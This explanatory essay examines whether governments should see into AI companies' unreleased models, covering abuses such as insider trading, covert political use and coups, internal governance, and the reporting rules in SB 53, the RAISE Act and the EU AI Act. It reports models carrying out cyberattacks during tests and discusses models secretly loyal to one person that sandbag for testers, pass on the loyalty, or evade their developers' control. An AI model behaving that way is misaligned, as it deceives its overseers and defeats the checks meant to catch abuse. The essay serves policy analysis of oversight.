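# Government visibility into unreleased AI models as a check on private power

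## Unreleased AI models and the case for outside visibility

AI companies use their strongest models internally before selling them, and some of those models never go on sale. Since 2025, a number of researchers have argued that governments should know more about these unreleased models. In November 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, took up part of this idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and outside evaluators working inside the companies.

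Unreleased AI models raise concerns about accidents and theft, and also about misuse by the people who control them. Someone with a model that nobody else has could use it to beat competitors, sway politics or build weapons, and outsiders might find out too late. One proposed check is *visibility*, which means that someone outside the company reliably knows which models exist, what they can do, who uses them and for what. Whether a government with that knowledge could stop the abuse is a separate and harder question.

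### From training to release

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the most capable models keep changing, laws usually define the term by *compute*, the amount of computation used to train the model.

Building an advanced AI model takes months. The company first trains the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, using many thousands of specialized chips. It then trains the model further to follow instructions, work through long problems and refuse dangerous requests. Along the way, engineers save versions called checkpoints, which can differ considerably. The research group Epoch AI describes two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026. The early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking tasks, and the April version was much stronger. People who disagreed about how good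 Mythos was had sometimes tested different versions under the same name. So even listing which models exist is harder than it sounds.

At some point in this process, staff start using the model for their own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. The term applies whether or not the model is ever released. Internal use can range from getting help with an email to handing whole projects to copies of the model that work with little supervision.

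Release can also be partial. In April 2026, Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, and certain customers had access to a limited preview, but the public had no access. By June, Anthropic was offering one new model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards, and to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted (Anthropic, 2026).

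Companies have several reasons to hold a model back, and some are good ones. Testing takes time, and OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public in 2023. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues for far more government oversight, but it also says this period of testing and refinement is a good thing. A company may also fear what customers would do with the model. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model, which has since come out, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

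The remaining reasons are commercial. A model that can do the work of software engineers and AI researchers is worth a lot to the company that owns it, and selling access gives rivals the same tool. Stix and colleagues offer a rough calculation of what such a tool could be worth. They assume that better algorithms currently cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that an in-house model raises this factor to nine. Algorithmic efficiency after *t* years is then E₀ × 9ᵗ instead of E₀ × 3ᵗ, where E₀ is the starting level. The company reaches a normal year's gain when 9ᵗ = 3, which takes six months. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it doubles the rate, since nine is three squared. Tripling it would take a yearly factor of 27, and the company would then reach a year's gain in four months.

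That was a hypothetical in April 2025, and the industry has since moved toward it. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though to less than twice its pace without AI, according to 吕 (2026) in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A doubling is one of the warning lines in the company's safety policy. A month later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

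### How far ahead the hidden models are

The public first heard of Mythos through a data leak. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported on a draft announcement in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic officially described the model on 7 April in its *System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's abilities and risks.

In a second disclosure, on 14 August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described a stronger model that the company calls only Model 2. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that staff were using it "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself), and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and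 never means to sell.

Anthropic tested Model 2 and Mythos 5 on 449 problems taken from its own research and development. Model 2 solved 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. The company guesses that a system able to replace its technical staff would need to solve at least 85%. But the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than the newer Mythos 5. On a broader index, Model 2 led Mythos 5 by about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the one earlier in the year, when Mythos Preview replaced Opus 4.6.

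Then on 30 November, Anthropic paused all general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The release pause, while it lasts, keeps open the gap between what the company has and what the public can use, though the training delay slows that gap's growth.

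Unreleased models are probably ahead of released ones by a matter of months. *How good is Mythos?* estimates from public test results that Mythos Preview was a month or two ahead of released models on average and about three months ahead on one demanding software engineering test. On hacking tests it was roughly level with GPT-5.5. Some published comparisons used the weaker early checkpoint, so the estimate could be low. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei expressing a similar view, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

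There are two reasons to worry about a lead of two or three months, even though it seems too short to let a company dominate anyone. First, nobody outside Anthropic can produce an estimate for Model 2 as outsiders did for Mythos, which some of them had been able to test. The figures on Model 2 come from Anthropic, which wrote that it was "less confident" in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer pick up improvements. Second, more gets done in a month when research runs faster. At double speed, a company two months ahead of its rivals has done four months' worth of ordinary work in that time.

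### What changes when the users are insiders

Models sold to the public have safeguards, including training to refuse harmful requests, filters that block dangerous answers, and monitoring of customers' use. Companies have strong reasons to invest in these because a scandal would drive customers away. Stix and colleagues argue that this incentive is weaker for models used only inside the company. Safeguards often reduce capability, and researchers commonly work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, so companies don't release them to the public. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that much of this was speculation, because companies published so little about their internal practices.

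The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from Anthropic's August Risk Report. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters that stop the company's models from giving out dangerous biological information. From May 2025 to April 2026, this affected about 50,000 outside contractors and some 133 million exchanges. The setting had also switched off logging, so the company's normal monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of actual misuse, which is somewhat reassuring, but the missing logs would have been the most important records to check. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a separate case from the same document, in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

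Insiders also have more control over the model than customers do. An employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every request, and could in principle tell the model to put that employee's interests first. The model may also have access to the company's code and chips, and to the files that make up its successors. A company can give access to the model to all staff, to selected teams or only to its leadership, and Stix and colleagues include the case in which only the chief executive has it. Limiting access lowers the risk of leaks and of misuse by junior staff, but it also means fewer people see how the model is used.

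When a public model behaves strangely, customers complain and academics write about it, but an unreleased model has no outside users to notice. Outsiders may also miss a sudden advance even if they watch for new data centers or a jump in electricity use, because, as Stix and colleagues point out, a company could make very rapid progress by improving only its software. An unreleased model can still affect people outside the company. After Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests, SiliconANGLE noted that one of the three was unreleased.

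### The argument for letting government see

The case for government visibility builds on these facts. Reduced to its steps, it runs like this:

1. Exclusive use of a model much stronger than anyone else's gives the people who control it power over others.
2. Secrecy hides any abuse of that power, because outsiders don't know what the model can do or what insiders are doing with it.
3. Outsiders who can see the abuse, or the preparations for it, can intervene.
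4. So the government should be able to see into the companies' unreleased models.

Two reports from April 2025 first set out the argument. In one, Stix and colleagues focus on secrecy and warn of an "undetected and unconstrained" accumulation of power. In one of their scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the company's next model. They may start with bad intentions or move gradually from harmless uses to personal ones. As part of the remedy, Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tell selected government agencies about a model's abilities, test results and safety measures before deploying it internally.

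The other report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) from the research organization Forethought, focuses on exclusive access, which Forethought considers one of three things that would make a coup easier. The others are AI workforces that obey a single leader and *secret loyalties*, hidden dispositions that someone trains into a model so that it serves a particular person or group. Forethought asks companies to share information about what their models can do and how they use their compute, and asks governments to build enough technical skill, in the legislature as well as the executive, to understand that information.

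Delaney and Acharya made a similar recommendation in August 2025, writing that policymakers were "flying blind". They had different concerns, though, namely foreign spies stealing a model and models that are unreliable or sabotaged. The difference affects what a reporting rule should ask. A government worried about theft needs to know how well a company guards its models, while one worried about the company's own leaders needs to know who is using the models and for what purpose, which is much more intrusive.

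Exclusive AI capability generally gives its holder power, but the frightening scenarios require more than a two-month lead. Forethought says its scenarios require AI well beyond what existed in 2025, better than the top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The main question is whether a small lead stays small. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading company pulls away; otherwise, rivals catch up before it can do much with its advantage.

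When a company's staff use a model heavily, its existence tends to get out, as happened with Mythos. How particular people use it mostly stays secret. Anyone can now read that Model 2 exists, but nobody outside Anthropic can look up what a given executive asked it to do last week. Forethought also argues that AI workers could replace the humans who might otherwise blow the whistle, which would make secrets easier to keep.

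### Seeing, being able to act, and acting

The weakest step in the argument is the one from seeing to intervening. A person can have visibility into a model without *enforcement power*, the legal authority to demand evidence, stop a use or impose a penalty. An agency can have both and still do nothing.

The aftermath of the cyberattacks that Anthropic's models carried out during tests gives a small example. Representative Greg Casar led a group in demanding information from Anthropic on 10 August 2026, and the company replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, his office listed the questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. They included which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, whether the company could now say that the three known incidents were the only ones, and whether anyone had warned it beforehand. These are sensible questions,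 but an individual member of Congress can only ask them, because subpoenas come from committees.

Embedded evaluators would see far more than Casar did. Amodei proposes giving outside groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor's agency can restrict the bank's business, while a nonprofit evaluator would have to rely on others to act on its reports.

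In some older industries, companies must satisfy a regulator before use begins. Stix and colleagues describe the US rules for a manufacturer that wants to test a new chemical on a limited market. Before the trial can lawfully start, the manufacturer must show the Environmental Protection Agency that the substance poses no unreasonable risk. It must then stay within the quantity and the number of people exposed that it declared. Under a rule that only requires reports, use continues until an official notices a problem, decides that it is serious and issues an order. Stix and colleagues suspect that a company run largely by AI could make decisions faster than human regulators can investigate them, in which case most of the danger could come from that delay.

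Even officials with the knowledge and authority to intervene may choose not to. The government may depend on the company's models for its own security work, or the people who stand to gain from the abuse may be in government themselves. Forethought counts heads of state among the most likely plotters, and concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends on the way to seizing power. It expects government oversight to hold up better than most safeguards because no company can remove it alone. That is much less reassuring if the company's chief executive is working with the head of state.

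## Naming the abuse to be detected: market, political and military advantage

Anyone designing a check on AI companies has to decide what it should catch. "Misuse of an unreleased model" is too vague for a reporting form. An executive who asks the company's best model which shares to buy leaves very different evidence from one who asks it to design a weapon. Some of what insiders could do is already a crime, but much of it is legal.

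### Markets

The simplest abuse is trading on the model's predictions. An insider gives the model public news and companies' financial statements, asks it what will happen next, and trades on the answer from a personal brokerage account. The insider can do this alone, with access to the model and a little compute. The broker or exchange will have a record of the trades, and the AI company will have a record of the questions if it logs them. Neither record proves much alone, since good trades can be luck and an employee might ask about a firm's earnings out of curiosity. An investigator would have to match the trades to the questions by time.

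The nearest real case involved a company's internal data, not an AI model. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Spagnuolo allegedly staked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Spagnuolo had allegedly seen the answers in Google's internal data, and allegedly made about $1.2 million. One bet was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of the year, which other traders thought almost impossible at the time, according to *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (Allyn, 2026).

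An access list would not have narrowed the search for a suspect much. An FBI official spoke of Spagnuolo's "elevated access", but Google told Allyn that every employee could use the tool. The bets were much more conspicuous. Before Google published its ranking, users of the chat service Discord had noticed the account and were advising each other to copy it.

OpenAI has had a similar problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that the company dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI has not named the person or described the trades. No insider is publicly known to have traded on an unreleased model's forecasts.

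The law here is stronger against employees than against companies. Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo under the Commodity Exchange Act, which carries up to ten years in prison, and the wire fraud statute, which carries up to twenty. The federal futures regulator filed a civil complaint the same day, according to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). The law firm Debevoise, in *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), advises companies to check whether their trading policies cover prediction markets.

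The case against Spagnuolo rests on the claim that the information belonged to Google. US insider trading law generally requires that the trader broke a duty to someone, such as an employer. An employee who secretly ran forecasts on the company's hidden model would probably have broken one. But a company that ran the forecasts itself, from public information, and traded with its own money would generally have broken no duty. It would be doing what hedge funds do, with a better tool. So the largest version of this abuse is probably legal, and a government that saw it might have nothing to prosecute.

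Entering other industries raises the same difficulty. Stix and colleagues imagine an AI company that could outcompete human businesses in almost any sector it chose to enter. The company would need products, customers and a great deal of compute to run so many AI workers, so outsiders would certainly see the results, but they might not see the cause. Competition law restricts some ways of winning or keeping a monopoly, but a company may lawfully win by being better. A competition authority would want to know whether the company was selling its customers a weaker model while using the stronger one to compete against them, which only information about internal use can settle.

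A third way to make money is to use a model that is very good at hacking to find software flaws nobody else knows about. An insider could sell the flaws, use them to steal, or bet against the affected company's shares before the flaws became public. One person could do this with modest compute and a version of the model that doesn't refuse such requests. The search would appear in usage logs, and a victim might eventually notice a break-in. Breaking into a computer system is a crime in most countries, but betting against a company after researching its products' weaknesses is generally legal in the United States.

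A company can also use such a model to hand out favors. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. This was sensible, but it let a private company decide who got protection first. A less scrupulous company could sell early access. There is no publicly known case of a company doing this, or of an insider selling flaws found with an unreleased model.

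### Politics

Political work needs even less equipment. Forethought expects that a leader with exclusive use of a large, highly skilled AI workforce could plan winning election campaigns, spread targeted disinformation, form useful alliances and find legal loopholes for concentrating power. Stix and colleagues add that a model could write persuasive material and predict people's psychological weak points. Writing a strategy memo takes almost no compute, and writing personal messages to millions of voters takes more, though still a small share of what a large AI company has. The model also does work that an ordinary campaign gives to pollsters, writers and consultants, who might otherwise have told a journalist what the campaign was doing.

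Political use of a secret model leaves little evidence outside the company. US lobbying and election rules mostly track money, requiring lobbyists to register and campaigns to report what they spend. An executive's conversation with a model about how to defeat a senator involves no reportable payment. Corporations may not give money or free services to federal candidates, so lending the model to a campaign could well break the law, but using it to plan the company's own lobbying would not.

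Forethought concedes that some of the misuse it worries about is hard to separate from lawful activity such as lobbying, and that a pattern may become visible only over many sessions. It therefore wants companies to log how people use the models and review the logs alongside each user's role and duties. A chief executive's lobbying plan would look normal in such a review. The reviewer would have to judge whether the politics behind it were legitimate, which would be uncomfortable for anyone, and more so for an official who works for one of the politicians involved.

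The documented cases involve a public chatbot, not a hidden model. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed its system prompt without authorization to produce a particular response on a political topic. That July, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, was looking up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI said Grok 4 had been trying to match the company's views, and changed the model's instructions.

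Users caught both problems because they could see the answers. The two incidents show that one person can change a chatbot's politics with a few lines of text, and that a chatbot can pick up its owner's views without anyone typing them in. Using an unreleased model to plan a campaign is different, and no example is publicly known. The lack of examples is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a campaign plan written by a secret model looks like any other good plan.

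### Military force

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI. A state might deploy autonomous weapons that obey a single leader, or that are secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. Insiders might hack a state's weapons or secretly build their own. Hacking weapons and building them require such different things that it would be hard to write a single reporting rule that covers both.

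Raising a private army today is slow and takes many people, so governments would notice. Forethought argues that AI could change this, because a single project's AI systems might contribute more thinking to military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots could then do the manufacturing without human workers who might raise the alarm. In one scenario, a company automates its own work, then much of the economy, and builds many factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones and uses the drones to take power.

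A company would need AI and robots far beyond today's to build its own military force. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1. The buildup would also leave plenty of evidence, because even a company with no human employees has to buy land, electricity and metal. But a factory for delivery drones looks much the same as a factory for armed ones until the owner switches production. US law requires licenses to make most military weapons, but it puts far fewer limits on designing one on a computer. Forethought wants governments to close that gap by overseeing advanced AI weapons research, and says private actors should never do such research alone.

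If a military relied heavily on autonomous weapons, someone with far better hacking tools than its defenders might disable some of them and take over the rest. Forethought thinks one weakness could expose many systems to attack at once, because a single company's AI might have designed most of them. One or two people could use the company's own computers to prepare the attack. The first break-in would be a crime, but until then nobody outside the company would see any sign of the attack.

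Usage logs therefore matter a great deal for catching a planned cyberattack but much less for catching a secret arms factory, which ordinary inspectors and customs officers could find. No insiders at an AI company are publicly known to have attempted either. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests don't count, because no insider was using the models to gain anything.

### What AI removes from an ordinary coup

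Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army didn't intervene. But even in a small coup, the plotters have to find soldiers who will obey, gain control of forces that answer to someone else, and outmaneuver opponents who have capable advisers of their own. Each of Forethought's three risk factors makes one of these steps easier.

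A leader with a loyal AI workforce would not need to persuade anyone to carry out orders. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, which has stopped many abuses, but AI replacements would obey if their makers had trained them to. Forethought suggests such a workforce could arise without any plot. In its scenario, a company trains AI engineers to follow every legal instruction, rejecting calls from staff for ethical limits because these would slow the work. The AI engineers would then do things that are harmful but not clearly illegal, which Forethought thinks might include planting a secret loyalty in the next model.

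Secret loyalties in AI models could give someone military power without official command. An executive has no authority over soldiers, but might sell the army models that seem to serve it until the executive gives an order. The executive could plant the loyalty in a model used for AI research, which could pass it on to each later generation, instead of planting it directly in military software. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of skilled work, and colleagues would probably have noticed, but if research were automated, there would be no colleagues to notice. Outside testers might also find the loyalty very hard to detect, particularly if their own tools were weaker than the model's.

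A plotter normally faces lawyers, generals and security experts who are about as good as the plotter's own. Exclusive access to a much stronger model would give the plotter better advice than these opponents have, and perhaps better weapons. This imbalance could arise between companies or inside one. Forethought expects companies to restrict dangerous abilities even among their own staff, while chief executives get unrestricted and unmonitored use by citing productivity or legal risk.

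Exclusive access is the risk factor closest to the present situation. The other two depend on governments and armies handing important work to AI, but this one requires only a company with a strong model and a short list of users. It is also the easiest to report, because a company can state who may use its best model and with which safeguards. But that statement could be misleading if the model is secretly loyal. Forethought points out that such a model could help its master fully while performing badly for everyone else, including testers.

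### Progress that outsiders cannot see

The danger of exclusive access depends on how fast the lead grows. In an example from Stix and colleagues, AI raises a company's yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold, so it makes a normal year's progress in six months. If its rivals stay at threefold, the company's advantage after *t* years is 9ᵗ ÷ 3ᵗ, or 3ᵗ. Its algorithms are about 1.7 times as efficient as theirs after six months and three times as efficient after a year. Measured in months of normal progress, the lead grows by one month every month, so a company that starts two months ahead will be a year ahead after ten months.

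That calculation assumes that the rivals get no help from AI, which is unlikely. If they instead reach the same doubled speed two months later, they stay two months behind, and the leader's algorithms are 9 to the power of one-sixth, or about 1.4 times, as efficient as theirs. This lead is commercially useful but too small to overthrow a government with.

Either estimate could be wrong. Stix and colleagues expect each new model to speed up work on the next, which would make progress come in jumps and grow faster than a steady ninefold. But researchers need chips to test ideas, and AI systems doing research also need chips to run. If its supply of chips is fixed, a company's progress might be limited by chips rather than ideas.

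Better algorithms are hard to detect from outside because they let a company get more from the same hardware. Suppose a company trains a model on 90,000 chips for three months. A year later, with algorithms nine times as efficient, it could train an equally good model on 10,000 chips in the same time. If it used all 90,000 again, it would get a model that would previously have needed 810,000. Its buildings, power use and chip orders would look the same in both years, so someone counting chips from satellite photographs would conclude that it had made no progress.

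Laws that define frontier models by training compute might eventually miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The public normally learns about progress from product launches, but there is no launch when a company keeps a model to itself. The remaining evidence is inside the company, in how it divides its chips, who uses the models and how much of the research the models do.

Stix and colleagues argue that a company's use of unreleased models could hide a deliberate seizure of power, because ordinary corporate wrongdoing needs assistants and leaves paperwork, and a model can remove the need for both. They also describe an unintentional version, in which governments might come to depend on one company's models for advice and important operations until the people who control the models hold political power that nobody voted to give them. No particular act would reveal this dependence,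 so officials would have to notice it in their own purchasing and habits.

### Who inside the company could refuse

AI companies already have internal checks. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and shareholders can usually replace the board. These checks work best against an employee who cheats the company, and less well when the company uses its model to enrich itself, because shareholders profit from that.

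Anthropic's arrangements are unusually elaborate, with five classes of stock in its October 2026 filing to go public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with five seats, one of them vacant, elect a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9% of the vote, and Anthropic warns them that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome.

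A rogue founder could not use the founders' share alone. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power does not expire, so if the chief executive abused a model, the trustees could in principle elect directors who would stop the abuse, whatever the other shareholders wanted.

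The trustees and directors would first have to find out. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust's original design, which entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain major board decisions. That notice would not cover requests to a model for stock tips or a lobbying plan, because these are not board decisions. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL. But the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from some of the stock exchange's usual independence rules. The company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the nominations and governance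 committee.

OpenAI's main internal safeguard came from state governments, through conditions it accepted from the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the two states won. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year the controlling nonprofit must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. The Delaware Attorney General also gets advance notice of major changes to the company's governance.

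These conditions give a state official some insight into who controls OpenAI, which is more than most governments have into any AI company, but not into who uses its models. The duty to put the mission first does little if the directors never learn that they have a decision to make.

Other companies depend more on one person. Mark Zuckerberg has extra voting power at Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes, and Musk has it at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, credits supervoting shares with letting Alphabet's founders fund long bets that paid off, but writes that they kept failing leaders in place at other companies. An owner with enough votes to choose the board can replace directors who object to how the owner uses a model, so this internal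 check lasts only as long as the owner wants it.

### How likely any of this is

Skeptics can fairly point out that the leading companies are only months apart, so none has an advantage large enough to abuse. Forethought replies that the number of serious competitors will probably shrink, citing an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by early 2027. It also argues that a leader could extend a temporary advantage by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on rivals or sabotaging them. No lasting gap had opened by late 2026.

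The objection is therefore strong against the coup scenarios, which need a long and growing lead, but much weaker against the market abuses. A trader only needs to be right a few days before everyone else, and someone looking for a software flaw only needs to find it first, so two months is plenty of time for either.

Another objection is that staff would talk, and sometimes they do. *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) summarizes a November 2026 Axios report that employees at both companies feared their best internal models had become too powerful to release safely. But an engineer who knows how good a model is may not know how the chief executive uses it. The OpenAI trading case reached the public after a senior executive told staff about the dismissal in an internal message, which might never have been sent if that executive had been the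 one trading.

Automation may leave fewer people who could talk, as Forethought warns, but for now the companies still employ many researchers.

The remaining objection is that the whole argument is speculative, and the coup scenarios do depend on AI, robots and autonomous armies that don't exist yet. Forethought responds that safeguards have to be ready before the capabilities arrive, and that many people who would seize power if given an easy chance would never seek one out. If so, fairly modest obstacles could prevent most attempts.

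This is a good argument for precautions that impose little burden, such as keeping logs that executives can't switch off, but a weaker one for letting officials read everything a company does with its models. Such access has drawbacks now and mostly protects against events that may never happen. The trading cases don't depend on such speculation. Prosecutors already say that a technology worker made more than a million dollars in under two months by trading on confidential data, and a good forecasting model would give insiders better information to trade on.

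## Finding out what companies already have to report

Some AI companies already have to tell a government about models they use only internally. As of December 2026, one American state requires this, similar laws take effect in two more states on 1 January 2027, and European Union rules probably require it in some cases. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. The people who wrote these rules were mostly thinking about weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control, so the rules are poorly suited to an executive who quietly uses a model to trade or to win an election.

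### California's law and its two copies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that only a handful of models had passed the computing threshold by mid-2026 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

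A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits *catastrophic risk*. Among other things, the framework must cover how the company reviews the risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", and how it stops insiders and outsiders from copying or altering an unreleased model without authorization. The company must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. Release here means making the model available to a third party, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

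The law requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Cal OES accepts the summaries confidentially, as its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains. The law does not require the company to list its models, attach test results or explain its methods.

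The definition of catastrophic risk decides what goes into those summaries. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
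- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois adopted the same definition and quarterly summaries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments aligning it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports.

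Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and many of its duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Its main addition, due in 2028, is a yearly audit by an outside firm to check whether the company has followed the law's framework and transparency rules. The company must publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed.

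New York and Illinois also make large developers register and name their owners. A privately held company has to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded one has to list only those with at least 50%. So a company that goes public, as Anthropic has filed to do, would have to disclose less about its owners under these rules.

Crowell & Moring say the state laws reach any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which includes practically every major developer. That test works for public models, but a hidden model has no public users. The New York State Senate limited the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If a company builds a model in San Francisco and no one in New York works on it or uses it, New York probably can't require the company to report it.

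In California, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for failing to register. These sums are small for the companies involved, since the main duties apply only to those earning more than half a billion dollars a year. Violations include failing to send a required summary, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk and breaking the company's own framework.

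If a company wrote into its framework that it would log how executives use its best model, the state could fine it for failing to do so. But no state requires companies to make that promise, and a company could later remove it from the framework as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Europe's wider and less certain rules

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A Code of Practice, published the month before, sets out how companies that sign it can comply. It takes close reading to tell whether either covers a model that never leaves the company, and Kwon and Casper (2026) have done much of that reading in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

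The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal tools. But its rules for general-purpose models mention only models placed on the market. Kwon and Casper point to recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff usually work with a model through software that gives it tools and access to files, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in regular use would count as placed on the market. They also think that the Act's exemption for scientific research would not cover a company that uses a model to speed up commercial development.

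This conclusion may be optimistic. Recital 97 lifts the model rules where a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could try to claim that exception for much of its internal strategy work. Kwon and Casper's argument also concerns internal use inside the EU, and the leading American companies do much of their work elsewhere.

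If the rules do apply, regulators could learn more from them than from the American ones. Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations in training, which can be before training ends. Under the Code, a company that places a model on the market must also send regulators a detailed Model Report with its test results. For models that stay internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their reading of recital 97, because a model that counts as placed on the market should need a Model Report too. Companies have an incentive to prefer the reading that requires them to report less.

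The possible fines are much larger than in the United States. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

### Washington's voluntary arrangements

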